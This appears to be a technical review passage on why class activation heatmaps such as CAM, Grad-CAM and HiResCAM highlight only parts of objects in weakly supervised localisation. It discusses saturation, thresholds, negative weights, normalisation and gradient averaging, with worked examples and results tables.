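According to the information-bottleneck principle, the best features $T$ for classifying an image $X$ discard as much of the image as they can while keeping what they need to predict the label $Y$. Formally, they minimise $I(X;T) - \beta I(T;Y)$, where $\beta$ sets the weight given to prediction. If the head is enough to identify a dog, keeping information about its legs as well increases $I(X;T)$ without increasing $I(T;Y)$, even if the legs alone would also have identified it.

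Lee, Choi and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits. They trained a network with five convolutional layers to distinguish 2 from 8. In a tenth of the images, they added a small shape at a random position, a circle for a 2 or a square for an 8. The shape was a perfectly reliable clue, but it was redundant because the digit was always there. They measured how strongly each layer responded to changes in the pixels of the digit, the shape and the background. The response to the background fell in the early layers. The responses to the digit and the shape fell gradually, and the response to the shape had almost disappeared by the final layer.

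The experiment shows that a network can neglect a clue that separates the classes perfectly. It does not fully establish that redundancy was the reason, because the shapes were also rare. A network trained with a circle in one image out of ten has less opportunity to learn from the circle than from the digit.

"Reducing Information Bottleneck for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation" attributes the loss of information in the final layer to saturation. A sigmoid turns a class score of 5 into a probability of 0.993, which leaves a gradient of only 0.007, so features that could have raised the score beyond 5 have almost no effect on the training loss. The paper's method briefly fine-tunes a trained classifier for each image with a loss that has no sigmoid, $-\min(600, y^c)$, which rewards every increase in the score equally until it reaches 600. It also replaces average pooling with a version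 that leaves out the cells with the highest map values, so that the extra score has to come from the rest of the image. The final heatmap is the sum of the maps from all the fine-tuning steps.

Mean IoU on PASCAL VOC rose from 48.8% to 56.5%. Fine-tuning with the sigmoid in place reached only 50.5%, so most of the gain did not come from the extra training on each image. The new pooling contributed little, since the method still reached 54.8% with ordinary averaging. Coverage rose from 66.4% to 78.9% and precision from 66.0% to 67.3%, so the maps grew mainly by including more of the object.

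This is good evidence that saturation helps to keep maps small. The inequality explains less than the name of the account suggests, since it would also hold for a network that relied on the whole dog. CAM and Grad-CAM use the score before the sigmoid or softmax, so saturation can shrink the map only through the weights that training has produced. Fine-tuning changes those weights, so the wider map describes the altered network and is not a more complete account of what the original network used.

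### Training methods that widen the map

If the first two premises are right, a network should use more of the object when the most discriminative part is missing from some training images. The methods mentioned earlier that hide or erase parts of the training images rely on this idea. Hide-and-Seek divides each image into a grid and hides random patches. ACoL (adversarial complementary learning) trains two classifiers together. It erases the region the first highlights most strongly, so the second has to use what is left, and then combines their maps.

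The results for birds were uneven. In the published box scores that Xu and colleagues compiled for VGG-16 networks, plain CAM located 56.0% of the birds, Hide-and-Seek 71.6% and ACoL 54.1%. But Hide-and-Seek's advantage on this network disappeared in the re-evaluation by Choe and colleagues. Box scores also don't show whether the maps had grown.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2019) write in *Combinational Class Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* that erasing methods can enlarge the map efficiently but often highlight the background when an image has too few discriminative regions. This happens because the label stays the same after erasing. Sun and colleagues describe the extreme case, where training continues after the entire object has been erased. The network is then trained to predict "dog" from an image without a dog, and it can lower the loss only by using the background,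 such as the floor or the lawn.

CutMix pastes a patch from one training image into another and divides the label between the two classes in proportion to their areas. This bears on the first premise because the correct answer now depends on area. If a quarter of the picture shows a cat and the rest a dog, a network that responds fully to the dog's head alone will tend to give the dog the wrong share. Localisation scores have not consistently improved, though one would expect wider maps. Xu and colleagues list changes of between −1.4 and +0.8 points for three networks trained on birds. Yasuki and Taki trained six versions of a newer network, RepLKNet, with and without a set of augmentations that included CutMix. The score rose in three versions and fell in three, with changes from −5.8 to +4.0 points.

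The comparison by Lee, Choi and colleagues is more informative about extent because it gives precision and coverage. It includes their own method, RIB, another that trains with automatically generated sub-categories, and SEAM, which uses self-attention to refine the map according to relations between pixels. All figures are percentages for PASCAL VOC, and the last two columns give the IoU for two individual classes.

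| Method | Precision | Coverage | Boat | Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 66.0 | 66.4 | 35.3 | 51.3 |
| Sub-categories | 61.0 | 77.2 | 34.1 | 53.1 |
| SEAM | 66.8 | 76.8 | 31.0 | 54.2 |
| RIB | 67.3 | 78.9 | 38.8 | 55.1 |

All three methods covered at least ten points more of the objects than the baseline, so changes in training can make maps considerably wider. Only the sub-category method lost precision overall.

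The most serious challenge to a strong version of the argument comes from networks that produce wide maps without being trained to do so. Yasuki and Taki trained three recent designs as ordinary classifiers of bird species and computed plain CAMs. The maps from ConvNeXt, which has filters of 7 × 7 cells, and RepLKNet, which has filters up to 31 × 31, tended to cover the entire bird. The best RepLKNet located 91.0% of the birds, compared with 73.2% for CAM with an older ResNet. Filter size is unlikely to be the main cause, although researchers had expected larger filters to help because they let a cell draw on more of the image. The largest filters in the third design, SLaK, are 51 × 51 or more, but its maps stayed on small parts of the bird.

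Yasuki and Taki attribute the wide maps to the feature maps. In ConvNeXt and RepLKNet, a single pattern covering the whole bird accounted for more than half of the variation in the feature maps. Before training, with random weights, SLaK already tended to combine large weights with small pooled values, while ConvNeXt and RepLKNet did not. Training history also matters, because six RepLKNet models that Yasuki and Taki fine-tuned without extra augmentation scored from 55.6% to 85.3%.

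These networks learned from species labels with an ordinary classification loss, and some of them still produced maps of whole birds. As the first premise would suggest, the loss therefore permits narrow maps but does not make them inevitable. The tendency described by the second premise was still present. When Yasuki and Taki built a map from only RepLKNet's more heavily weighted channels, it was concentrated on small parts, and the broad map came from the channels with small weights. A wide map from such a network also does not prove that it used the tail as well as the head, because a cell over the tail can contain information about the head.

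### Breeds, boats and small objects

Whether a part is discriminative depends on the other classes. If a classifier only has to separate dogs from cars, then fur, legs and tail are all useful. Among the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, a dog shares fur and four legs with the cat, the horse, the cow and the sheep. Lee, Kim and Shim show a photograph of a cow that also activated their network's map for "horse", which they attribute to the similar texture of the animals' skin. ImageNet has many dog breeds as separate classes, so fur helps distinguish a dog from a car but not from dogs of other breeds. Most of the remaining loss comes from confusing one breed with another, and only features that differ between breeds can reduce it.

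Finer labels can produce larger maps, as the sub-category method in the table shows. It groups the images of each class by the similarity of their features, treats the groups as additional classes, and trains the classifier on those labels too. Coverage rose from 66.4% to 77.2%, probably because the groups differ in other parts of the object than the original classes do. If some groups of dogs differ in coat or posture, for example, the body helps the classifier tell them apart. Bird species also often differ in their plumage from head to tail, which may partly explain the whole-bird maps. The map depends on where the classes differ, so training on breed labels favours the head only if the breeds differ most there.

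Training can also reward evidence from outside the object, such as the water in photographs of ducks. Water likewise separates "boat" from most other classes in PASCAL VOC. Yang and colleagues note that some methods for enlarging maps tend to highlight the ocean in pictures of ships and the woods in pictures of birds. The map can then cover too little of the boat and too much of the sea.

For classes that usually appear with the same background, widening the map can make it worse. SEAM increased coverage over all classes by about ten points, but its IoU for boats fell from 35.3% to 31.0%. The sub-category method lost about a point on boats. Most likely, part of the added area was water, though the IoU for one class is not enough to confirm this. RIB raised the IoU for boats to 38.8%, and all three methods improved on trains, which usually appear with rails. The risk of adding background therefore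 did not always outweigh what these methods gained on the object.

The map of a small object can be larger than the object even when the network uses evidence from only part of it. On a 7 × 7 grid over a 224-pixel image, each cell is 32 × 32 pixels, so a ball of 20 × 20 pixels may lie entirely within one cell. If only that cell is highlighted, coverage is 1, but precision is at most 400/1024, or 0.39. With average pooling, evidence in one cell has to be 49 times as strong as evidence in all 49 cells to produce the same score. Lee, Kim and Shim cite a related concern that averaging may penalise small segments. A network can compensate by using evidence from the surroundings, such as the grass of a playing field, which enlarges the map further. The network may have recognised the ball by its stitching alone, but the map cannot show this because the stitching and the rest of the ball lie in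 the same cell.

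## How channel weights, negative evidence and thresholds set the highlighted area

A trained network produces fixed feature maps for a given photograph, but the size of the highlighted region also depends on how the person drawing the heatmap weights the channels, handles negative values and sets the threshold. In *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Bae, Noh and Kim (2020) changed only the treatment of negative weights and the threshold for a VGG-16 network that classifies bird species. The network still named 69.95% of the birds correctly, but the share of birds it located, at an IoU of 0.5, rose from 53.68% to 76.42%. They drew each map for the correct species, whether or not the network had named it.

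### One map, several thresholds

In the nine-cell example, the scaled values of the six dog cells are 1.00, 0.19, 0.09, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.04. Zhou and colleagues' threshold of 20% of the maximum highlights only the head cell, so coverage is one sixth. Selvaraju and colleagues' threshold of 15% also highlights the trunk cell below the head, which raises coverage to one third. A threshold just above zero highlights all six cells. Precision is 1 at all three thresholds because the example's background is exactly zero, but in a real map a lower threshold usually highlights some background too.

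The choice of threshold matters more because object and background pixels don't have clearly different values. In *F-CAM*, Belharbi, Sarraf and colleagues (2021) plotted the distribution of CAM values for the bird photographs and for OpenImages, a more varied collection with pixel masks. The values formed a single peak near zero, with no second peak for the object, so a small change in the threshold can move many pixels into or out of the highlighted region. On the birds, localisation was best at thresholds close to zero and worsened sharply as the threshold rose.

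Part of that peak is background, which fills most of the picture when the object is small. Still, the best threshold was often so low that the predicted box included parts of the bird where the heatmap showed no visible colour. So a person looking at the colours and a program drawing the box can get quite different extents from the same map.

Belharbi and colleagues then trained a decoder, an extra network that turns the coarse map into a full-resolution one. It learns from pixels sampled in the map's strongest and weakest areas, and its training also favours large regions whose edges follow the colours of the image. The decoder's values gather near 0 and 1, so the exact threshold matters much less. The share of birds located, averaged over three networks, rose from 63.9% to 86.5%. But the training loss pushes every pixel towards a definite "object" or "background", so a value near 1 on the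 tail does not mean that the classifier found strong evidence there.

### The maximum as a reference

A threshold set as a percentage of the maximum depends on the cell with the highest value. If the head cell in the example had a value of 18.8 instead of 9.4, the trunk cell below it would fall from 19% of the maximum to 10%, even though its evidence had not changed.

Bae and colleagues found that the strongest activations of different channels often fall in the same small area, so CAM produces a very high peak there when it adds the channels together. In one of the two images they compare, the values drop steeply from such a peak, and the usual threshold keeps 23% of the pixels. In the other, the values decline almost in a straight line, and the same threshold keeps 40%.

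To fix this, they replace the maximum with a percentile, usually the 90th, which is the value that 90% of the pixels do not exceed. They set the threshold at 35% of that value, which keeps about 35% of the pixels in both images. In the nine-cell example, interpolating between the two highest values gives a 90th percentile of 3.32. A threshold at 20% of that is 0.66, which keeps the head and all three trunk cells. A threshold at 35% is 1.16, which keeps only the head and the trunk cell below it.

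Setting the threshold at 35% of the map's 90th percentile causes problems for small objects. Every pixel above the 90th percentile also exceeds the threshold, so the highlighted region always covers at least about a tenth of the image. For a ball that fills 2% of the image, precision cannot exceed about 0.2. If most of the map is close to zero, the percentile can be too, and almost any positive value then passes the threshold. Bae and colleagues considered only percentiles from the 80th upwards for this reason.

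A different reference value moves the cut-off but keeps the cells in the same order, and the trunk is still far weaker than the head. Changing their relative strength requires different channel weights.

### Large weights for small areas

Average pooling tends to give larger weights to channels that are active in small areas. In a bird classifier that Bae and colleagues examined, a head channel and a body channel had similar maximum activations and added almost the same amount to the class score. But the head channel had a weight of 0.04, compared with 0.01 for the body channel, so the peak on the head was about four times as high in the map.

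They replace global average pooling with thresholded average pooling, which averages each channel only over the cells where it is clearly active:

$$p_k = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \mathbf{1}[A_{ij}^k > \tau_k]\,A_{ij}^k}{\sum_{i,j} \mathbf{1}[A_{ij}^k > \tau_k]}, \qquad \tau_k = \theta \max_{i,j} A_{ij}^k$$

The bracket $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for cells above the channel's own threshold and 0 otherwise. For VGG-16, $\theta$ is 0.1. In the nine-cell example, the head channel is active in two cells, and its mean is now 5 instead of 1.11. The fur channel is active in six cells, and its mean is now 3 instead of 2. Suppose each channel contributes as much to the retrained network's score as before, 1.11 from the head and 0.40 from the fur. The weights are then 0.22 and 0.13, so the head channel's weight is less than twice the fur channel's, down from five times. The other two trunk cells rise from 9%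 of the maximum to 24%, and a 20% threshold now highlights four of the six dog cells.

This wider map no longer adds up to the class score, because the pooling divides each channel by its number of active cells, while the map still adds the weighted activations without dividing them. In the example, the head cell still supplies 69% of the score but now makes up only 49% of the map's total, so the head looks less important than it was.

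Thresholded pooling also requires retraining, which produces a different network. In the VGG-16 experiment, classification accuracy on the birds rose from 69.95% to 74.91%.

### Negative weights inside the object

A channel with a negative weight lowers the map wherever it is active. This makes the object stand out when the channel responds only to the background, but such channels often respond to the object itself. In an example from Bae and colleagues, a channel that detects cats' bodies has a negative weight for the class "dog". The channel also responds to dogs' bodies, which look similar, so it darkens the body in the map for "dog".

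To find out how common this is, they built one map from the channels with positive weights and another from those with negative weights, then measured how much of each fell inside the human-drawn box. The two distributions were almost identical for both birds and ImageNet.

Bae and colleagues' remedy, negative weight clamping, sets every negative weight to zero before adding the channels, whereas the ReLU in Grad-CAM acts only on the finished sum. If one channel adds 3 to a trunk cell and another subtracts 4, the ReLU turns the sum of −1 into 0, while clamping leaves the cell at 3. They found that clamping did not let in more background, because the positively weighted channels were mostly active on the object, and strongly enough to keep the background below the threshold.

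Clamping cannot restore a part that no positively weighted channel covers. Suppose the fur channel's weight is −0.2 instead of 0.2. Without clamping, the head cell is 8.6, the trunk cell below it is 0.2, the other two trunk cells are −0.8 and the legs are −0.4. With clamping, the head cell rises to 9 and the trunk cell below it to 1, but the other four dog cells rise only to zero.

The table below shows the percentage of objects that plain CAM located with VGG-16 after each change. All maps are for the correct class.

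| Change | Retraining | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 53.68 | 59.65 |
| Thresholded pooling | yes | 64.10 | 62.38 |
| Clamping | no | 64.30 | 60.44 |
| Percentile | no | 65.90 | 62.08 |
| Clamping and percentile | no | 76.42 | 62.77 |
| All three | yes | 80.72 | 62.68 |

On the birds, each change alone adds more than ten points, and combining clamping with the percentile threshold gives almost exactly the sum of their separate gains. On ImageNet, no combination adds much more than three points. Bae and colleagues suggest that the birds gain more because species share feathers and wings, so the parts that distinguish them are small and leave more of the object to recover. They also suggest that subtracting the negatively weighted channels is useful on ImageNet, because its photographs often contain several objects and these channels tend to be active on objects of other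 classes.

Clamping helps locate the dog, but it removes part of the network's computation from the map. For example, the map can omit a cat-body channel that lowered the score for "dog". The mean of a clamped map is higher than the class score by exactly the amount that the omitted channels subtracted.

A part of the object can also stay dark without any negative weights. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Bridging the Gap between Classification and Localization for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, treat the activations of all channels in one cell as a vector $F_{ij}$ and the class's weights as another vector $w^c$. The map value is then a product of three factors:

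$$M_{ij}^c = \lVert w^c \rVert \, \lVert F_{ij} \rVert \cos(w^c, F_{ij})$$

The length of $F_{ij}$, the vector of channel activations at a cell, measures how active the cell is. The cosine between $F_{ij}$ and the class weights measures how well the cell's mixture of channels matches the mixture that counts towards the class. In the bird photographs studied, the wings and bodies were strongly active but matched poorly, so they were dark in the map. Training does little to prevent this, because only the average of all the cells has to match the class weights.

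The same thing happens in the original nine-cell example. The trunk cell (2,2) is 43% as active as the head, but its cosine is only 0.20, while the head's is almost 1, so its value in the map is 9% of the head's. A map of activity alone would put all six dog cells above 20%, but it would be the same for every class and would also highlight any cat in the photograph.

### Scaling a map that contains negative values

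Grad-CAM's ReLU removes negative values before scaling. Many localisation studies use plain CAM without a ReLU, so their scaling method can change the highlighted area considerably. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) compared four scaling methods in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*. The most common is min-max normalisation, which turns the lowest value into 0 and the highest into 1.

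If a map ranges from −0.1 to 0.4, min-max normalisation gives a cell with no evidence for or against the class a value of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which equals a 20% threshold. Dividing by the maximum alone would leave the cell at 0. With the negative fur weight from above, min-max normalisation makes the empty background (0.09) brighter than the dog's legs (0.04) and most of its trunk (0).

In some photographs, a small spot in the map has an exceptionally low value. Subtracting that value raises all the other cells, so the highlighted region fills almost the entire image. Kim and colleagues examined this for a VGG-16 trained on birds with Hide-and-Seek. Almost every image whose map went below −0.07 failed at a strict IoU of 0.7. The highlighted region in these images was far too large, although the same classifier produced small regions for other birds.

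Their own method, inferior value removal, subtracts a chosen percentile instead of the minimum and sets the maximum to 1. The table gives plain CAM's scores under each method, averaged over three networks. For birds and ImageNet, the score is the percentage of objects located using the heatmap threshold that worked best, averaged over IoU requirements of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For OpenImages, it is pixel average precision, the area under the curve of precision against coverage at all thresholds.

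| Value set to 0 | Value set to 1 | Birds | ImageNet | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Maximum | 61.13 | 62.36 | 60.01 |
| Zero | Maximum | 62.37 | 63.50 | 61.37 |
| Minimum | 90th percentile | 60.23 | 63.57 | 57.21 |
| Chosen percentile | Maximum | 64.29 | 64.18 | 60.62 |

The third row uses the published code for Bae and colleagues' percentile method. The method added 12 points on the birds in their experiment, but here it does slightly worse than min-max normalisation. Much of the original gain therefore probably came from a better-placed cut-off, which a lower percentage of the maximum might also have provided. The code also subtracts the minimum first, so the method is as vulnerable as min-max normalisation to a single very low spot.

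For the bird images, the best percentile to subtract was between the 45th and the 60th, depending on the network. Values at those percentiles were already positive, so subtracting them removed some of the map's weak positive area, which improved the boxes. For ImageNet, the best percentile was between the 25th and the 35th. On OpenImages, removing any low values this way made the result worse, and dividing by the maximum worked best. Kim and colleagues conclude that the method should suit the dataset and the network.

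### Softmax and the zero point of a weight

*Beyond Softmax* argues that a negative weight need not mean that a feature counts against the class, because softmax ignores any constant added to all class scores, as the previous section noted. In that section's example, raising the fur channel's weight for every class enlarged the highlighted region, and lowering it shrinks the region.

Suppose the fur channel's weight falls by 0.4 for every class, from 0.2 to −0.2 in the case of "dog". The channel's mean is 2, so every class score falls by 0.8 and every probability stays the same. The map for "dog" now matches the one in the clamping example, with 8.6 at the head, 0.2 in the cell below it and, after the ReLU, zero everywhere else. A threshold just above zero now highlights two cells instead of six. *Beyond Softmax* describes these effects as two distortions, shifted scores and lost signs, but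 both occur because softmax gives the same probabilities when every score shifts by the same amount.

The new map still matches the class score. Before the ReLU, its nine values add up to 6.4, and their mean, 0.71, is exactly the new score for "dog", down from 1.51. But the score has no natural zero point in a softmax classifier, so one has to decide which quantity the map should explain.

One option is to map the score for "dog" minus the average score of all classes. Subtracting the average removes any constant shift, so this map would be the same before and after the change. Fur would count as evidence for "dog" only to the extent that its weight for "dog" is above its average weight across all classes. The shift also cancels in Finer-CAM, which compares two classes.

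Ordinary CAM probably comes close to this already, because plain gradient descent usually leaves a channel's average weight over all classes near zero. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also pulls that average towards zero. So although two networks with identical probabilities can have very different maps, normal training is unlikely to produce an extreme case. A map that leaves out the fur may explain reasonably well why the network preferred one breed to the others without showing everything in the picture that looks like a dog.

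*Beyond Softmax* proposes a sigmoid branch that removes the ambiguity by training a separate yes-or-no decision for each class. Its results for Grad-CAM on ImageNet are mixed. The table's fixed-threshold columns give the percentage of objects located with the class known, a threshold of 20% of the heatmap's maximum and a required IoU of 0.5. The other two columns use the best threshold and average over three IoU requirements.

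| Network | Fixed, softmax | Fixed, sigmoid | Best, softmax | Best, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 49.02 | 59.43 | 52.49 | 60.17 |
| ResNet-50 | 55.28 | 53.61 | 57.04 | 57.98 |
| InceptionV3 | 46.35 | 45.18 | 52.30 | 53.06 |

With the threshold fixed at 20%, VGG-16 gained more than ten points and the other two networks lost more than one. With the best threshold, all three improved, two of them by less than a point. The losses may therefore come partly from a fixed threshold that does not suit the new maps.

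Some of the improvement also comes from clamping, which keeps only the positive weights of the sigmoid branch and was used for the maps in the table. For plain CAM on ResNet-50, the branch raised the fixed-threshold score from 60.80% to 62.68% with clamping but lowered it to 50.22% without clamping. The comparison does not include the original softmax weights with clamping, so it does not show how much the sigmoid itself contributed. In one case, the sigmoid branch helped without clamping, raising the score for Grad-CAM on VGG-16 from 49.02% to 56.90%.

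The result also depends on how much weight positive examples get when the new branch is trained. Each ImageNet photograph is a positive example for one class and a negative example for 999, so the training gives positive examples 999 times the weight. With equal weights, Grad-CAM on VGG-16 located only 12.45% of the objects. Both versions had the same features and predicted class, so the difference came from the new branch. A map from this branch shows what supports the branch's own yes-or-no score, which the network does not use to name the class.

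### Other ways of weighting gradients

Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM leave the network unchanged and only process its gradients differently. Grad-CAM++ still gives each channel a single weight but calculates it with higher-order derivatives, which describe how the gradients themselves change. Its purpose is to handle images that contain several objects of the same class. LayerCAM, as described earlier, gives each cell its own weight and ignores negative gradients. (HiResCAM also works cell by cell but keeps them.)

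In a network with global average pooling, a channel's gradient is the same in every cell of the last convolutional layer. LayerCAM ignores negative gradients, so its map from that layer is the same, after scaling, as a CAM map with negative class weights set to zero. LayerCAM's map can differ in earlier layers, where the gradient varies from cell to cell.

The published scores fit this. Belharbi and colleagues tested the methods on three networks with global average pooling and chose the best threshold for each. On average, Grad-CAM located 68.2% of the birds, Grad-CAM++ 76.4% and LayerCAM 78.6%. On OpenImages, the three methods scored almost the same, with pixel average precision between 61.2% and 61.5%. Clamping had likewise helped much more with birds than with ImageNet.

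However, the differences between methods are not entirely reliable. Plain CAM located only 63.9% of the birds in the same comparison, although on such networks its map should match Grad-CAM's apart from the ReLU. Belharbi and colleagues selected the trained network separately for each method, based on how well it located objects, which may explain much of the gap. The treatment of negative values may also contribute.

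Cai and Abhayaratne show how strongly such rankings depend on the threshold. They calculated mean IoU on the PASCAL VOC training images at thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

| Method | Best threshold | Average over all thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 46.51 | 26.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 44.83 | 25.64 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 43.61 | 26.75 |
| LayerCAM | 54.02 | 26.59 |
| Region-CAM | 60.12 | 38.39 |

At its best threshold, LayerCAM is more than seven points ahead of CAM, but averaged over all thresholds it is slightly behind. Cai and Abhayaratne explain that LayerCAM, which here combines several layers, gives high values to a few scattered spots and low values to most of the object. A low threshold captures much of the object, while a high one leaves only the spots. So whether LayerCAM highlights a larger region than CAM depends on the threshold.

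Region-CAM spreads the values more evenly. It adds up the positive gradients of all channels in each cell, without multiplying them by the feature maps, and combines the results from several layers. It then sorts a layer's cells into ten groups by feature similarity and replaces each cell's value with its group's average. It repeats this step from a deep layer to shallower ones, whose finer grids follow the edges of objects more closely.

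The combined gradients alone reached a mean IoU of 54.09%, about the same as LayerCAM, and the averaging raised this to 60.12%. The score was lower with 5 groups (58.29%) and with 25 (58.20%). Cai and Abhayaratne suggest that using too few groups mixes the object with the background and using too many breaks it into fragments.

The grouping uses only the similarity of the features, not their effect on the class score. If a dog's leg is grouped with its chest, and the chest strongly influenced the score, the leg becomes brighter even if the network would have given the same score without the leg.

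## Whether the highlighted cells are the ones the model used

Grad-CAM can highlight a cell that lowered the class score. Draelos and Carin trace this to averaging each channel's gradients over the grid. The average becomes the channel's only weight, so a channel that raises the score in one place and lowers it in another gets the same weight in both.

### What averaging does to a cell

Grad-CAM can highlight a cell that lowers the class score. Suppose a layer has one channel and two cells, both with an activation of 3, and the gradient is +2 in the first cell and −1 in the second. If the rest of the network is a single weighted sum, these gradients are also its weights, and the class score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 3 = 3. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.5 and gives each cell 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so both cells are bright red after scaling. But if the second cell's activation fell to 0, the score would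 rise from 3 to 6.

HiResCAM, the method that Draelos and Carin propose instead, skips the average and multiplies each activation by the gradient in the same cell:

$$H_{ij}^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\, A_{ij}^k$$

The two cells now get 6 and −3. The ReLU replaces the −3 with 0, so the heatmap highlights only the first cell. The averaging step also hides differences in strength. With gradients of 3 and 1, HiResCAM gives the cells 9 and 3, while Grad-CAM gives them both 6.

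Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. Such a layer has a separate weight for every channel in every cell, and the class score is the sum of all the activations times their weights, plus a constant. The gradient of each activation is its weight, so HiResCAM's values before the ReLU add up to the class score, apart from the constant. Grad-CAM's values generally don't, although in the two-cell example they also add up to 3 because the activations are equal. If the activations were 4 and 2 instead, the score would be 8 − 2 = 6, but Grad-CAM's values would add up to 2 + 1 = 3.

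In the proof, a cell counts as "used" only if its activations raised the score compared with activations of zero. The second cell in the example also affected the score, by lowering it, but it is dark in the final HiResCAM map.

The objection applies to networks such as VGG-16 that have several fully connected layers. In networks with global average pooling, such as standard ResNets, it applies to the earlier layers but not to the last convolutional layer. Each channel's gradient is the same in every cell of that last layer, so HiResCAM gives the same map there as CAM and Grad-CAM.

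Draelos and Carin claim no guarantee for HiResCAM in those cases either. A gradient describes the effect of a small change, and multiplying it by the whole activation assumes that the rate stays constant down to zero. Suppose, for example, that two cells have activations $a$ and $b$, and the score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 4)$. If both activations are 3, the score is 2 and both gradients are 1, so HiResCAM gives each cell 3, for a total of three times the score. Setting either activation to zero would lower the score by only 2. Where a trustworthy explanation matters, Draelos and Carin recommend either CAM on a network with global average pooling or HiResCAM on a network with one fully connected layer.

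### Whether averaging shrinks or enlarges the region

Averaging added a cell to the highlighted region in the first example, but it can also remove one. If the second gradient is −3 instead of −1, the average is −0.5 and both cells get −1.5. The ReLU then leaves a blank map, even though the first cell still adds 6 to the score. Which effect is more common depends on the gradients of real networks.

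Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on the PASCAL VOC 2012 validation images. They modified a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to end in one fully connected layer without global average pooling, because the two methods would otherwise have produced identical maps. They then measured the distance between each map and the locations the network had used. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class because the proof defines those locations as the HiResCAM map. For Grad-CAM on the ResNet, the distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. These distances show that the two methods differ, but not which one highlights more.

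Draelos and Carin had people compare the ResNet's two maps for 250 randomly chosen pairs of an image and a class. The maps were shown side by side, without saying which was which. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged which highlighted region was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the named object. Five people answered each question for each pair, so the 42 workers gave 3,750 answers in total, 1,250 of them about size. The table shows how often workers judged each map's region to be bigger, for six of the 20 classes. The remaining answers in each row were that the regions were equally big.

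| Class | Grad-CAM bigger | HiResCAM bigger |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 71% | 14% |
| Horse | 68% | 16% |
| Bird | 57% | 29% |
| Cow | 44% | 44% |
| Bottle | 40% | 54% |
| Potted plant | 22% | 68% |

Workers judged Grad-CAM's region to be the bigger one more often in 16 classes, and HiResCAM's in three. The average class had only 12 or 13 image pairs, so the figures for a single class are rough. In most classes, the workers also found Grad-CAM's region rounder and more focused on the object. (Its IoU with the human masks was slightly higher too, which Draelos and Carin do not accept as evidence of faithfulness.)

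The likely reason is that a channel can respond to most of an object while the final layer gives it a large positive weight in only a few cells. Averaging spreads that weight over the whole grid, so the channel's entire pattern appears in the map. In Draelos and Carin's worked example, Grad-CAM put more emphasis than HiResCAM on channels that happened to cover more of the object.

The extra area can mislead. For a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans, Draelos and Carin show two lung findings for which Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs for the same network and scans. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the error occurs.

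Potted plants seem to be the exception, but even there the area Grad-CAM leaves out may not be part of the plant. In one of the paper's illustrations, Grad-CAM highlighted only the plant, while HiResCAM also highlighted other parts of the image. Someone who saw only the Grad-CAM map would have concluded that the network recognised the plant without using its surroundings.

Averaging the gradients does not explain partial maps in general. It enlarges the highlighted region more often than it shrinks it, and in networks with global average pooling it has no effect on the last layer. The maps of animal heads that Zhou and colleagues published in 2015 came from CAM, which doesn't average gradients.

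### From cells to pixels

HiResCAM's guarantee covers the cells of the last convolutional layer. Each cell's activation depends on its receptive field, the area of the photograph containing every pixel that can affect it. This area is much larger than the square the heatmap colours for that cell, so the colour does not describe only the pixels underneath, though a reader may naturally assume it does.

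The filters and pooling steps determine the size of a receptive field. A 3 × 3 filter applied to the image covers 3 pixels in each direction. A second 3 × 3 filter on top of it covers 5, because each of its three inputs draws on 3 neighbouring pixels. After a pooling step halves the grid, neighbouring cells are two pixels apart, so each further 3 × 3 filter adds 4 pixels instead of 2. This increase doubles again after every later pooling step. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the receptive field covers 196 pixels in each direction.

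That layer has a grid of 14 × 14 cells for a 224-pixel image, so each cell covers a square of 16 × 16 pixels in the heatmap. But a cell near the middle can respond to an area of 196 × 196 pixels, its receptive field, which is 77% of the image. In a ResNet-50, the receptive field of a cell in the last layer is larger than the whole image. A pixel near the centre of the receptive field usually has more influence on the cell than one at the edge, because it reaches the cell through many more combinations of filter positions.

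The activation in a red cell over a dog's shoulder may therefore come from the dog's ear, and the activation in a cell over the head may come partly from the neck. HiResCAM has the same limitation because, like Grad-CAM, it starts from the activations and doesn't trace them back to the pixels.

Some networks include a channel-attention module, which computes the mean and maximum of each channel over the grid and uses them to strengthen or weaken entire channels. After such a module, every cell depends to some degree on the whole picture, including parts outside the receptive field it would otherwise have.

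Normally, nobody knows which pixels a trained network uses, so it is hard to prove that a heatmap highlights the wrong ones. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024), Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau trained a classifier similar to VGG that could not use the lower part of each image. Most of the CAM-based methods they examined still gave positive values to that part. They also mathematically analysed a simple network of this kind with random weights, and found the same behaviour in Grad-CAM.

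Averaging the gradients can by itself make Grad-CAM highlight cells the model did not use. Suppose a fully connected layer ignores the bottom half of the grid, so that one channel has a gradient of 2 in the top cell and 0 in the bottom cell. Both cells have an activation of 3, because the convolutional filters respond to the same pattern in both places. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM gives both cells 3, while HiResCAM gives them 6 and 0. Similarly, a Grad-CAM map of a dog could highlight legs that the classifier could not use, which would make the map look more complete.

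### Comparing the map with covered patches

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM's faithfulness by comparing it with occlusion, the method Zeiler and Fergus had applied to the Pomeranian. They covered patches of each image and checked whether those that changed the class score most also had the highest values in the heatmap.

Selvaraju and colleagues measured the agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if both methods put the patches in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Over 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, the average was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.220 for a competing method called c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM, and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the earlier methods.

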